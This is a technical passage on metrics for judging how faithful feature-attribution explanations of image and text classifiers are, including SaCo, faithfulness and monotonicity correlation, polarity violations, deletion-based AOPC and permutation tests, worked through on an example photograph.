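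The known properties of the Gini correlation also carry over to SaCo. Sang and colleagues note that the Gini correlation doesn't change under any strictly increasing transformation of the quantity that enters by rank. An experimenter can therefore measure influence as a drop in the class's probability or in its log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, and get the same SaCo. The Pearson correlation for the photograph would change, but only from 0.67 to 0.64.

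Any pair of quantities has two Gini correlations, which generally differ. The second weights each pair of groups by the gap in *influence* and uses only the ranks of the scores. For the photograph, the influence gaps add up to 0.85, of which the two violations account for 0.20, so the coefficient is 0.53. Sharpening the scores cannot change this coefficient because it leaves their ranking unchanged.

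Swapping the roles would also make the coefficient less sensitive to near-ties. In the earlier example, SaCo jumped from 0.57 to 0.93 when B's influence rose from 0.09 to 0.11, passing D's 0.10. The swapped version only moves from 0.67 to 0.74, because B and D are nearly tied in influence and so their pair has little weight. However, it would not penalize a heatmap more for putting B far above D than for putting it barely above. Which version is better depends on whether the user reads the heatmap for its ranking or for its contrasts.

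### Correlation over random subsets

All the rules so far use the influence of one group at a time. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed a test that replaces several features at once, now usually called faithfulness correlation. The experimenter fixes a subset size, draws many random subsets of that size, and replaces all the features in a subset with reference values. For each subset $S$, this gives the total attribution score and the resulting change in the output $f$, and the result is the correlation between the two across subsets:

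$$\mu_F = \underset{S}{\operatorname{corr}}\left(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to r})\right)$$

where $a_i$ is the score of feature $i$. In practice, researchers use the Pearson correlation. The test matches the strongest reading of an attribution score more closely than a count of violations does, since Bhatt and colleagues start from the requirement that the change in output should be *proportional* to the summed scores. But a Pearson correlation of 1 only requires a straight line, which need not pass through zero.

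If features acted independently, so that the influence of a subset was always the sum of its members' influences, the subsets would add nothing. When one draws $m$ of $n$ features at random, the covariance between the summed scores and the summed influences is the covariance over single features times

$$\frac{m(n-m)}{n-1}$$

The two variances contain the same factor, so it cancels from the correlation. Over all subsets of two groups from the photograph, the correlation would be 0.67, exactly the same as the Pearson correlation for single groups.

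Apart from sampling error, any difference between the two figures must therefore come from interactions between features. Suppose that B and C each show one of the elephant's ears and that either is enough for the model. Replacing them one at a time lowers the confidence by 0.05 and 0.20, but replacing both might lower it by 0.60, an interaction that tests replacing single groups cannot detect. If the effects add up for all other pairs of groups, this one interaction lowers the correlation over subsets of two to 0.52.

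The main practical difficulty is the number of subsets. A 224 by 224 pixel image divides into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and there are roughly $10^{27}$ ways to choose 20 of them. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a random sample of subsets may give an inaccurate estimate. The evaluator must also choose the subset size, much like the number of groups in SaCo.

The test is still in use. *H-Sets* (2026), which introduces a method for finding sets of interacting features in image classifiers, reports a higher faithfulness correlation for the method than for five others on every dataset and network it covers. It averages the scores in each subset instead of summing them, which makes no difference when all subsets have the same size. Random subsets seem to suit a method about interactions, so its lead may not hold in a test that replaces single groups.

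### Dropping the sign

In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) argue that a feature matters to the extent that the prediction would become imprecise if the feature's value were unknown. They let the feature take many possible values, rather than a single replacement, while the others stay fixed, and average the resulting error relative to the original output. Their monotonicity correlation test is the Spearman correlation between this expected error and the absolute attribution score.

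Taking absolute values makes sense here because the expected error, like the waveform difference in the pulse study, has no direction. However, the test then cannot detect wrong signs. Reversing the sign of every score would not change a method's monotonicity correlation, but it would change its SaCo from, say, 0.57 to −0.57.

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also begin by requiring proportionality, but a Spearman correlation can only test the order. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, makes the same slip. It says that monotonicity correlation measures whether higher-scored features have a "proportionally larger effect", but defines the measure as a Spearman correlation between the absolute scores of feature groups and the variances of the output. Scores of 1,000, 2 and 1 would have a perfect Spearman correlation with effects of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

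*DocXEval* also includes a test called "monotonicity", which starts from a blank reference input, adds the groups back from least to most important, and checks whether the output keeps rising. Despite its name, the test is more like deletion-based evaluation than a correlation over separate replacements.

Non-sensitivity, a companion measure by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, counts the features that have a score of zero although the model depends on them, plus those that have a nonzero score although the model ignores them. This is a useful check on a table with a dozen columns, but it is less useful for pixels because many methods rarely produce a score of exactly zero.

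Researchers often report faithfulness correlation and monotonicity correlation together, and the two don't always agree. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) reports both for a range of explanation methods on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The figures below are for ResNet50, an image classifier from 2015. The gradient ascent method takes five steps from the original picture in the direction that raises the class score and uses the total change as the explanation.

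| Method | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.241 | 0.275 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.278 | 0.231 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.244 | 0.350 |

In the table, gradient ascent is the best of the three methods by faithfulness correlation and the worst by monotonicity correlation. The counting rule may not be the only cause, since the two tests also differ in how they disturb the picture and how they treat signs. Choosing a method by "faithfulness" therefore makes sense only if one says which measure is meant.

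The scores also vary widely around their averages. For the plain gradient, the standard deviation of the faithfulness correlation across pictures is 0.36, larger than the mean of 0.241. If the values were normally distributed, about a quarter of the pictures would have a negative correlation. Satkiewicz and colleagues warn against treating any single metric as a definitive measure of explanation quality.

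### Top feature against bottom feature

The simplest rule compares only the features with the highest and lowest scores. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) uses it as one of five checks borrowed from software engineering. In metamorphic testing, a tester states how the output should change when the input changes, without needing to know the correct output. For attribution scores, shifting a feature with a larger absolute score should change the prediction more than shifting a feature with a smaller one by the same amount.

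They tried this on two datasets, one for predicting Californian house prices from 8 features and one for predicting red wine quality from 11 chemical measurements. For each dataset, they trained 85 models of six types and kept every model whose error was within 15% of the best one's. That left 16 models for the houses and 27 for the wines, all built from decision trees. A set of about equally accurate models like this is called a Rashomon set. They explained the predictions with SHAP and with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour around one input, and ran the checks on 50 test inputs.

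The strict score is the share of inputs for which shifting the top feature changes the prediction more than shifting the bottom feature. Spieker and colleagues also report the Spearman correlation, over all features, between the absolute scores and the absolute changes in the prediction.

| Data and method | Strict violations | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Houses, SHAP | 6% | 0.626 |
| Houses, LIME | 6% | 0.711 |
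| Wines, SHAP | 26% | 0.290 |
| Wines, LIME | 20% | 0.313 |

Random scores had a Spearman correlation of about zero, and without ties they would fail the strict test about half the time, so all four results are much better than chance. But they look better on the strict test than on Spearman correlation. SHAP passes the strict test on 74% of the wine inputs, while its Spearman correlation over all 11 features is only 0.29.

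The strict score uses only one pair of features, out of 28 pairs when there are eight features and 55 when there are eleven. That pair is also the easiest to order correctly, since a method has to be badly wrong to confuse the top feature with the bottom one. The score is therefore reasonable for detecting gross failures but poor for comparing decent methods. On the house data, it does not distinguish SHAP from LIME, although their rank correlations differ by 0.085. The elephant photograph passes the test with every set of scores considered so far, because A always has the highest score and D the lowest.

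The output of a tree-based model is a step function, so a modest shift in a feature may not change the prediction. If neither the top nor the bottom feature has any effect, the strict rule counts this tie as a violation, because the top feature has not moved the prediction more than the bottom one. SaCo would count it as a success. Spieker and colleagues note that the Spearman correlation is also sensitive to ties, and that all their results depend on the size of the shift, which they set after preliminary experiments.

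They also checked whether, for the two features with the highest scores, the ratio of the prediction changes was close to the ratio of the scores. The ratios were not close for 51% of the house inputs with SHAP and 33% with LIME, and for about 70% of the wine inputs with either method. They conclude that the sizes of the scores are poorly calibrated even where the order is right. If that holds more generally, the gaps between scores are a doubtful choice of weights, and SaCo would not detect the problem because it uses the sizes as weights without testing them. The evidence covers only two small tables and the top two features, so it justifies caution about weighted coefficients but does not refute them.

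### Polarity violations

None of these rules checks directly whether a positive score belongs to a feature that supports the prediction. Liu and colleagues designed a separate test for this in 2022. For each input, they take the single feature $x^*$ with the largest absolute score $a^*$, replace it, and measure its influence. The input counts as a violation if

$$a^* \times \text{influence}(x^*) < 0$$

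that is, if the score and the influence have opposite signs. The violation ratio of a method is the share of inputs for which this happens. A feature with an influence of exactly zero does not count as a violation.

They applied the test to nine explanation methods on nine datasets, with tasks ranging from sorting news articles by topic to answering questions about pictures. The models, typical of 2017 to 2020, were recurrent and convolutional networks with an attention layer, and two transformers for pictures and text, VisualBERT and LXMERT. Because the way a feature is removed might affect the sign of its influence, they averaged every result over three removal methods. The first deletes the feature, which shortens the input. The second sets the attention it receives to zero. The third replaces it with a mask token or, for an image region, with zeros.

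Raw attention had high violation ratios of 0.31 on Yelp reviews, 0.28 on AGNews articles and 0.40 on VQA 2.0's questions about pictures. When Liu and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by its gradient, the ratios fell to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06.

One can object that raw attention isn't meant to show whether a word supports or suppresses the prediction, so a large weight on a suppressing word is an error only if the reader takes "large" to mean "supports the prediction". Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that readers do take it that way. They show a review containing both "good service" and "horrible garbage", which the model classifies as negative. Raw attention gives both phrases positive weights, so a reader trying to explain the classification cannot tell which phrase counted towards it.

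Their follow-up experiment helps to determine how much of the difference is due to the sign. They tested two more variants, one that multiplies attention by the absolute value of the gradient and one that multiplies it by only the gradient's sign. When each feature has a single attention weight, adding or removing the sign does not change which feature has the largest absolute score, so each row of the table tests the same features with and without a sign. The ratios are for Yelp, AGNews and VQA 2.0, in that order.

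| Top feature chosen by | All scores positive | Sign of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 0.31, 0.28, 0.40 | 0.16, 0.18, 0.27 |
| Attention and gradient size | 0.15, 0.07, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 |

Adding the sign lowers the ratio in every case, so the objection has some force: raw attention loses partly because it has no way to express suppression. But the first column contains only unsigned scores, and there too the ratio falls, from 0.28 to 0.07 on AGNews. Taking the size of the gradient into account leads to a different top feature, one that more often supports the prediction. Part of raw attention's poor result thus comes from the features it highlights, and a reader who wants supporting evidence has a reason to avoid it even when comparing unsigned maps. (In transformers with several attention weights per feature, averaging them can change which feature comes top, so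 the grid is only approximate there.)

If the scores are read only as amounts of influence, though, a top-ranked feature that strongly suppresses the prediction is not an error. A rule based on absolute values, such as monotonicity correlation, is the appropriate test of that reading.

The averages over all datasets put these ratios in perspective, because they include random attribution.

| Method | Networks with an attention layer | Transformers |
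|---|---|---|
| Random attribution | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Raw attention | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Input times gradient | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention times gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |
| Transformer-MM | not applicable | 0.212 |

On the transformers, raw attention was barely better than random, and multiplying the input by its gradient was slightly worse. Transformer-MM had the lowest violation ratio, and it also had the highest SaCo in the comparison by Wu and colleagues. Even so, its top feature had the wrong sign about one time in five. Liu and colleagues suspected that the networks' depth caused the violations. When they added layers to the simpler models on two review datasets, the violation ratio rose for almost every method.

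They also found that other measures miss these failures. For LXMERT, scores on four common tests were much the same for inputs with many violations as for inputs with few. One of the four was a rank correlation based on absolute scores, which could hardly have detected a wrong sign.

The test is deliberately narrow. It counts a violation the same whether the confidence rises by 0.001 or by 0.3, so some of the violations in the ratio may involve features that hardly matter. It also checks only one feature per input. In the examples that Liu and colleagues plotted, features with lower scores often had the right sign even when the top one did not, which they think is probably why tests that average over many features miss the problem. Counting polarity violations over all the features would probably show a smaller share of violations in the same explanations, but it would give less weight to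 the top feature, which a reader is most likely to notice.

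## How deletion-based evaluation differs

Every measurement in the tests so far starts from the complete input. Deletion-based evaluation instead removes features one after another, from highest attribution score to lowest, without restoring them. The experimenter measures how quickly the model's confidence in its original prediction falls. If the prediction depends mainly on the highest-scored features, confidence should drop sharply early on.

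### Deletion, insertion and AOPC

The usual way of summarising such a run comes from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. Let $x^{(0)}$ be the original picture and $x^{(k)}$ the picture after the $k$ highest-scored groups have gone. The area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC, is the average drop in confidence over all steps:

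$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x^{(k)})\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of removals, and the sum includes step 0, where the drop is zero. A higher AOPC counts as better. Samek and colleagues call this removal order "most relevant first".

The four replacements in the elephant photograph don't determine a deletion curve, because each replaced only one group and the curve depends on removing groups together. If we assume for now that the effects add up, removing A, B, C and D cumulatively takes the confidence from 0.80 to 0.50, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.15. The drops from 0.80, including the 0 before any removal, are 0, 0.30, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.65, and their average gives an AOPC of 0.37.

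*RISE* (2018) introduced a pair of closely related measures, deletion and insertion. For deletion, the experimenter computes the area under the confidence curve itself, so a lower value is better. For insertion, the experimenter starts from a blank or blurred picture and adds the features back, highest score first, so a higher value is better. With $N$ features, the two areas are

$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p(\hat{y} \mid x \text{ without the top } k)$$

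$$\text{insertion} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} p(\hat{y} \mid \text{only the top } k \text{ of } x)$$

For the photograph, deletion is 0.34 and insertion is 0.61. Deletion and AOPC contain the same information about a single picture, since the remaining confidence and the drop add up to the original confidence. Insertion differs because a picture with only the top $k$ features has lost its $N-k$ lowest-scored ones, so an insertion curve is a "least relevant first" deletion curve read backwards, provided both use the same replacement.

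*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion over insertion because the early steps of deletion stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from a black image unlike anything the model normally sees. This advantage fades as deletion continues, because removing everything leaves the same black image. The paper also reports that different kinds of heatmap score well on the two measures. Changing only the fineness of one method's grid improved its deletion area from 0.097 to 0.090 but worsened its insertion area from 0.402 to 0.340.

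### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Researchers who work on text use the same idea under other names. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of language models, define two measures for a rationale $r$, meaning a set of words that supposedly supports the prediction:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \text{ without } r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r \text{ alone})$$

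High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence fell when the words were removed. Sufficiency should be *low*, which means the words alone nearly reproduce the original confidence. To apply the measures to a list of scores, DeYoung and colleagues take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words in turn and average the results, again counting a step with no removal. Shanklin and colleagues show that AOPC and comprehensiveness score the model's responses in the same way and differ only in which altered inputs they use.

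The metric names can mislead because papers define them differently. Wu and colleagues use "comprehensiveness" for the drop in confidence when the *least* important pixels are deleted first, and a lower value is better. That is much closer to what DeYoung and colleagues call sufficiency.

### Cumulative removal and order alone

Deletion-based tests differ from SaCo in two ways. First, they remove groups cumulatively, so they never test the effect of removing only a low-ranked group from an otherwise complete picture. By the time the experimenter removes group D from the elephant photograph, A, B and C are already gone. Second, they use only the order of the scores. Changing the photograph's scores from 10, 6, 5 and 1 to 10, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 raised SaCo from 0.57 to 0.98 but left AOPC at 0.37, because the groups are still removed in the same order.

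The second difference is present in every case, whereas the first matters only when features interact. To see this, suppose the effects add up and the experimenter removes all $n$ groups. The group removed first contributes its influence to all $n$ of the later drops, the next one to $n-1$ of them, and so on. If $Q_i$ is the rank of group $i$'s score, with $n$ for the highest, then

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_i Q_i \times \text{influence}(G_i)$$

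For a model without interactions, AOPC combines the sizes of the influences with the ranks of the scores, as does the Gini correlation that weights each pair by the gap in influence. The two are equal once they have the same scale. For the photograph, the best possible order (A, C, D, B) has an AOPC of 0.41 and the worst (its reverse) has 0.24. If the midpoint, 0.325, becomes 0 and the best order becomes 1, the actual value of 0.37 becomes 0.53, which is the Gini correlation computed earlier. Cumulative deletion is therefore a pairwise test for such a model, with the roles of score and influence swapped relative to SaCo.

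The calculation also shows a practical weakness in how people usually report AOPC. A random order would have given 0.325 on average, so only 0.045 of the photograph's 0.37 reflects the order of the scores. The rest depends on how easily the picture loses its label when anything is removed, which has nothing to do with the explanation.

### How far the two kinds of test agree

Wu and colleagues measured how closely SaCo agrees with four deletion-based measures. Three of these remove the most important pixels first and record the model's accuracy, its confidence (AOPC) or its confidence on a logarithmic scale. The fourth removes the least important pixels first. They used ten explanation methods, three image datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet) and the same three vision transformers from 2021 as in the ablation of attention-based explanations.

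Wu and colleagues scored each picture with each measure and then correlated the resulting rankings. The rank correlation between SaCo and the deletion measures was between 0.18 and 0.22, while the deletion measures correlated with one another at 0.4764 on average. The researchers conclude that the existing measures mostly capture the effect of progressive removal and give too little weight to faithfulness.

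An image's AOPC predicts very little about its SaCo, so one kind of test can't replace the other. But correlation is symmetric, so it cannot show which of the two is the better measure of faithfulness. The comparison with 0.4764 is also weaker evidence than it appears, because three of the four deletion measures are computed from the same altered images and should resemble one another whether or not they are valid.

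Ranking pictures rather than methods probably lowered the figures too. A picture whose predicted label changes at the slightest disturbance gets a high AOPC with almost any explanation, judging by the share of 0.325 in the example, whereas SaCo is normalised within each picture. The two metrics could therefore rank the explanations of a given picture the same way and still rank the pictures themselves quite differently. Correlating the metrics' rankings of the methods within each picture would remove this effect.

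### Random scores as a test of the tests

Random attribution provides stronger evidence against the deletion measures. Wu and colleagues gave every pixel a score drawn from a uniform distribution and evaluated the result like any other explanation. SaCo was near zero on all three image collections. On the deletion measures, the random scores were comparable to published methods and sometimes did better than them, including Partial LRP, Transformer Attribution and ATTCAT. All three have respectable SaCo coefficients on ImageNet, from 0.31 to 0.39 with ten groups.

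Random scores average zero on SaCo by design, so that result is not an achievement in itself. They have no fixed average on AOPC, so the experimenter has to measure the random baseline for each model and subtract it, as Samek and colleagues did from the start. But subtracting the baseline doesn't help if a method that seems good on other grounds then scores below zero.

Wu and colleagues explained ViT-B's prediction for a picture of a linnet, a small finch, with Transformer Attribution, raw attention and random scores, then removed a tenth of the pixels at a time. With all three, the confidence had dropped by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were gone, and it hardly changed after that. Eight of the eleven points on such a curve, from 30% to 100%, are therefore nearly the same for any ranking. This alone makes the AOPC at least 0.65, and the explanations can differ much only at 10% and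 20%. SaCo, by contrast, was high for Transformer Attribution, lower for raw attention and close to zero for random scores.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the collapse comes more from the strangeness of the altered pictures than from missing evidence. Removing scattered pixels may make this worse. ViT-B reads a picture in patches of 256 pixels, so removing a random tenth of all pixels damages about 26 in every patch. Removing pixels in the order given by an attention heatmap takes out whole areas and leaves the other patches intact. Random scores can then lower the model's confidence faster than the heatmap does, for reasons unrelated to the pixels' importance.

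Some of this comes from how Wu and colleagues set up the deletion, and a different set-up might avoid it. Samek and colleagues removed 9-by-9-pixel squares and stopped after 100, when 15.7% of the picture was gone. They were interested only in the most relevant regions and said the order of the rest didn't matter. They tested 5,040 pictures from each of three collections, and a form of relevance propagation had the highest AOPC on all three. Even so, a gradient-based method fell below random order on one collection, SUN397, whose pictures differed from those the network was trained on.

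Results for text are also more favourable. DeYoung and colleagues reported comprehensiveness for three explanation methods and for random scores. The table shows the five tasks on which they used BERT, a 2018 language model, with an added recurrent layer. The random figures are averages over ten draws.

| Task | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.058 | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 |
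| Fact checking (FEVER) | 0.034 | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.029 | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.081 | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 |

LIME scored at least three times the random baseline on every task, while attention barely exceeded the baseline on three of the five. On sufficiency, attention did worse than random for sentence pairs, at 0.583 against 0.487. Cumulative deletion can therefore separate an informative ranking from noise. It did so here while removing at most half the words, and much less in most of the five steps. The failure that Wu and colleagues found holds for their models and settings, but not for deletion in general.

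### Reversing the order of removal

In the same experiments, Integrated Gradients ranked first among the ten methods on the three measures that remove the most important pixels first, but last on the measure that removes the least important pixels first. This held on all three image collections. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the deletion measures are inconsistent, and they point out that SaCo doesn't require choosing a removal order.

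Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, found a milder version of the problem with convolutional image classifiers, which preceded vision transformers. They ranked eight explanation methods in both removal orders for nine combinations of dataset and model. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings never exceeded 0.8, their threshold for strong agreement. They also tried a more careful way of filling in the removed pixels, designed to make the two orders agree, but the correlation was not strong in any of the four cases they tested.

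With only eight methods, though, a single unusual one can produce a low correlation, and Integrated Gradients is an example of such a method. If seven methods keep their relative order and the eighth moves from first place to last, rho falls from 1 to 0.33. Changing the model or the dataset disrupted the rankings as much as reversing the removal order did. Only 2 of 18 comparisons between models and 5 of 18 between datasets showed strong agreement. But rankings stayed stable when Duan and colleagues tested the same network at different stages of its training, so the results are not simply noise.

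Deletion tests can favour different explanations depending on whether they remove the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked features first. Whether this is a fault depends on what the two tests are expected to measure. If the features' effects are additive, the same ranking is best under both tests. If features interact, the tests measure different things, and their results can differ even when measurement is perfect.

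### When either of two features is enough

Interactions are also where cumulative deletion has its strongest case. Take a model with three features whose output is

- 0.9 if A or B is present,
- plus 0.05 if C is present,
- plus a constant 0.05.

A and B might again be the elephant's two ears. With everything present, the output is 1. Removing only A or only B doesn't change the output, because the other ear is still there. Removing C lowers it by 0.05. The influences of A, B and C are therefore 0, 0 and 0.05.

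If the features are added one by one, A comes before B in half of the possible orders and adds 0.9 in each of them. The Shapley scores are therefore 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.05 for C. SaCo gives these scores the worst possible coefficient, −1, although they would look like an excellent explanation to most people. The pair A and B is excluded because it has no attribution gap, and in both remaining pairs the feature with the much higher score has the smaller influence. Scores copied from the single replacements (0, 0 and 0.05) would get a perfect 1, even though they imply that only C matters.

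AOPC ranks the two orders the opposite way. Removing the features in the Shapley order A, B, C produces drops of 0, 0.90 and 0.95, for an AOPC of 0.46. The order C, A, B produces drops of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95, for an AOPC of 0.26. (Averaging over the three removals without step 0 gives 0.62 and 0.35.) A random order averages 0.33, so C, A, B scores worse than chance on AOPC despite its perfect SaCo. AOPC reflects the importance of the ears because cumulative removal eventually deletes both.

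The result reverses if the model's output gets its 0.9 only when *both* A and B are present, as when a model needs to see a trunk and an ear together. The Shapley scores are the same as before, but removing either A or B alone now lowers the output by 0.90. SaCo for the Shapley scores is therefore 1, and a method that ranked C above B would score lower. AOPC does not penalize that mistake. Once A is removed, the 0.9 is already lost, so removing B has no further effect, while removing C still lowers the output by 0.05. The order A, C, B therefore gets the best AOPC, even though it ranks a nearly irrelevant feature above an essential one.

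| Order of scores | Either suffices: AOPC | Either suffices: insertion | Both needed: AOPC | Both needed: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| A, C, B | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| C, A, B | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Insertion has the opposite weakness. If either ear is enough, the second one adds nothing, so insertion ranks A, C, B, the order with the worst AOPC, slightly ahead of A, B, C. If both features are needed, insertion ranks A, B, C clearly ahead. In each model, one measure ranks the wrong order slightly ahead and the other ranks it far behind. This is a good reason to report both, and it shows how the same method could do very well with one removal order and badly with the other without any measurement error.

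DeYoung and colleagues' definitions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness draw the same contrast. When either ear suffices, A alone is a sufficient rationale, since the output with only A is still 0.95. But its comprehensiveness is 0, because B can replace it. Only A and B together are comprehensive, with a score of 0.90.

Replacing one group at a time misses the influence of features that can substitute for each other, while cumulative deletion misses differences between features deleted after the prediction has collapsed. Photographs and long texts contain a lot of repetition, so a low SaCo on them is a reason to check what happens when several high-scoring groups are removed together. A high AOPC is a reason to check how early the curve flattened.

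### Training explanations to score well

Researchers used to design an explanation method first and measure its deletion score afterwards. Two papers from 2026 instead train a neural network to produce heatmaps that optimize the deletion and insertion scores.

*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) presents Ra-NEM, a method that attaches a second network to a fixed classifier. For each training picture, the second network produces a heatmap, and the procedure draws a random number $k$, keeps the $k$ highest-scored pixels and replaces the rest. Training adjusts the second network to raise the classifier's confidence in its original prediction. Because $k$ varies over the whole range, this is equivalent to increasing the area under the insertion curve. A tiny change in a score usually leaves the pixel order unchanged, so sorting gives the training no direction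 to follow. Ra-NEM therefore adds random noise to the scores and uses a smooth approximation of the top-$k$ choice when computing the adjustments.

Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with four classifiers, scoring it by insertion area minus deletion area. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, against 0.422 for the older method from *RISE* and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It ranked first on three of the classifiers but fifth on VGG16, a network from 2014, where it scored 0.139 below the top method. They think Ra-NEM sometimes highlights the wrong area because it predicts a heatmap from its training without running any tests on the picture itself.

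Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, train a similar network, AHA, on deletion and insertion together. AHA can also refine a heatmap with a few more training steps on the individual picture. The table gives results for ViT-B/16 on the 50,000 validation pictures of ImageNet. TIS removes sets of image patches to see which ones matter, and MDA searches for the best removal order for each picture separately. The last column gives the average percentage of confidence lost when the picture is multiplied by the heatmap, which darkens low-scored areas. Unlike deletion and insertion, this measure depends on the sizes of the scores.

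| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Confidence lost (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 22.9% |
| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 48.7% |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2% |
| AHA | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9% |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5% |

With refinement, AHA is the best method on both measures it was trained for, but TIS keeps a small lead on the measure AHA was not trained for. The gap between measures is larger for MDA, which has good deletion and insertion scores but loses nearly half the confidence. A method that optimises deletion should score well on it, so that score is not independent evidence of faithfulness. Occlusion's score on SaCo is not independent evidence either, because both rely on single replacements.

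Møller and colleagues have a reasonable answer to this. If deletion and insertion measure faithfulness, then the explanation with the best score is the most faithful one, and searching for it directly is better than hoping another method will find it. The best possible AOPC or deletion score for a given picture is unknown, so nobody could say how far a published method was from the best possible order. Three refinement steps lowered AHA's deletion area from 0.138 to 0.122, which shows that it was possible to improve on the best score from any of the other methods.

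But optimising the metric directly is much more likely to exploit its flaws than ordinary use is. Schinagl and colleagues warn that a network trained on single pixels could learn to exploit weaknesses of the classifier by finding specks that carry no evidence but whose removal disrupts its prediction. They therefore rank whole regions of the picture, vary the size and position of the regions during training, and penalise isolated peaks. These precautions are sensible, but they are needed because the heatmap with the best deletion score might otherwise be a poor explanation. Schinagl and colleagues themselves describe the two metrics as proxies for the quality of an explanation.

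Some of their checks are independent of the metric. They retrained a ViT-B/16 with a small white circle added to every training picture of sunglasses, until it recognised all the sunglasses pictures that contained a circle. An AHA network trained on the original classifier at first highlighted the usual features of sunglasses, but its heatmap moved to the circle as it was refined on the retrained classifier. The heatmap therefore matched what they knew the model had learned, though they show this with example pictures and don't report a success rate.

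Schinagl and colleagues trained an AHA network to explain ViT-B/32, then used its heatmaps to explain ViT-B/16. The heatmaps scored 0.650 on insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.715 for a network trained on ViT-B/16 itself. They see this as useful transfer between models that rely on similar evidence, which may well be right. It also means that heatmaps made without any information about a model can reach about 91% of the score of the network trained on that model.

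A ranking learned in this way has two further limits. Møller and colleagues prove that their training finds the best set of features of every size, but the proof assumes monotonicity, meaning that the best set of $n$ features is always part of the best set of $n+1$. They acknowledge that this is arguably unrealistic for many models. The example in which A and B are both needed violates it, because the best single feature to keep is C but the best pair is A and B. They also note that Ra-NEM's scores express only an order. The gaps between scores have no meaning, so SaCo would weight its pairs by arbitrary amounts. Kendall's tau on single replacements would be a fairer independent check.

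The scores can even be raised without changing the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a way to wrap a text classifier so that it responds differently to complete inputs than to inputs with missing words. On one medical task, comprehensiveness rose from 0.16 to 0.66 for LIME and from 0.05 to 0.65 for random scores, while the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) stayed at 58.2. SaCo has no protection against this kind of trick either. If a classifier gave every altered input the same low confidence, every pair would tie, and SaCo counts ties as successes.

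## From a coefficient to a significance test

The elephant photograph's SaCo of 0.57 seems to show fair agreement between scores and influences, but four groups can also fall into a fairly good order by luck. To find out how often that happens, an experimenter needs a null hypothesis, which describes how the data would arise if the scores carried no information about influence. The distribution of coefficients under this hypothesis is called the reference distribution. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a coefficient at least as high as the observed one. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less.

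Average coefficients also need a significance test. Wu and colleagues' best coefficient, 0.4558 for Transformer-MM, is an average over many pictures. Whether this average differs significantly from chance, or from another method's average, depends on the number of pictures and how much their coefficients vary.

### A permutation test on the photograph

If the scores were unrelated to the influences, all 4! = 24 ways of pairing the four scores with the four influences would be equally likely. A permutation test computes the coefficient for each pairing and counts how many match or exceed the observed value.

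| SaCo | Number of pairings |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 2 |
| 0.57 | 2 |
| below 0.57 | 18 |

Six of the 24 pairings reach 0.57, so a random shuffle of the influences does at least as well with probability p = 6/24 = 0.25. The unweighted measures give even weaker evidence. Nine pairings reach the photograph's Kendall's tau of 0.33 and nine reach its Spearman's rho of 0.40, so p = 0.375 for both.

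Four groups are too few for this test. Only a perfect coefficient has a p-value below 0.05 (1/24, or 0.042), and a heatmap with only B and C in the wrong order has a p-value of 0.083. Ten groups have 3,628,800 pairings, which a computer can check in full or sample at random. The test needs no further runs of the model, because it only rearranges influences that the experimenter has already measured.

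For $n$ groups with scores $x_i$ and mean score $\bar{x}$, the shuffled coefficients average zero if there are no tied influences, and their standard deviation is

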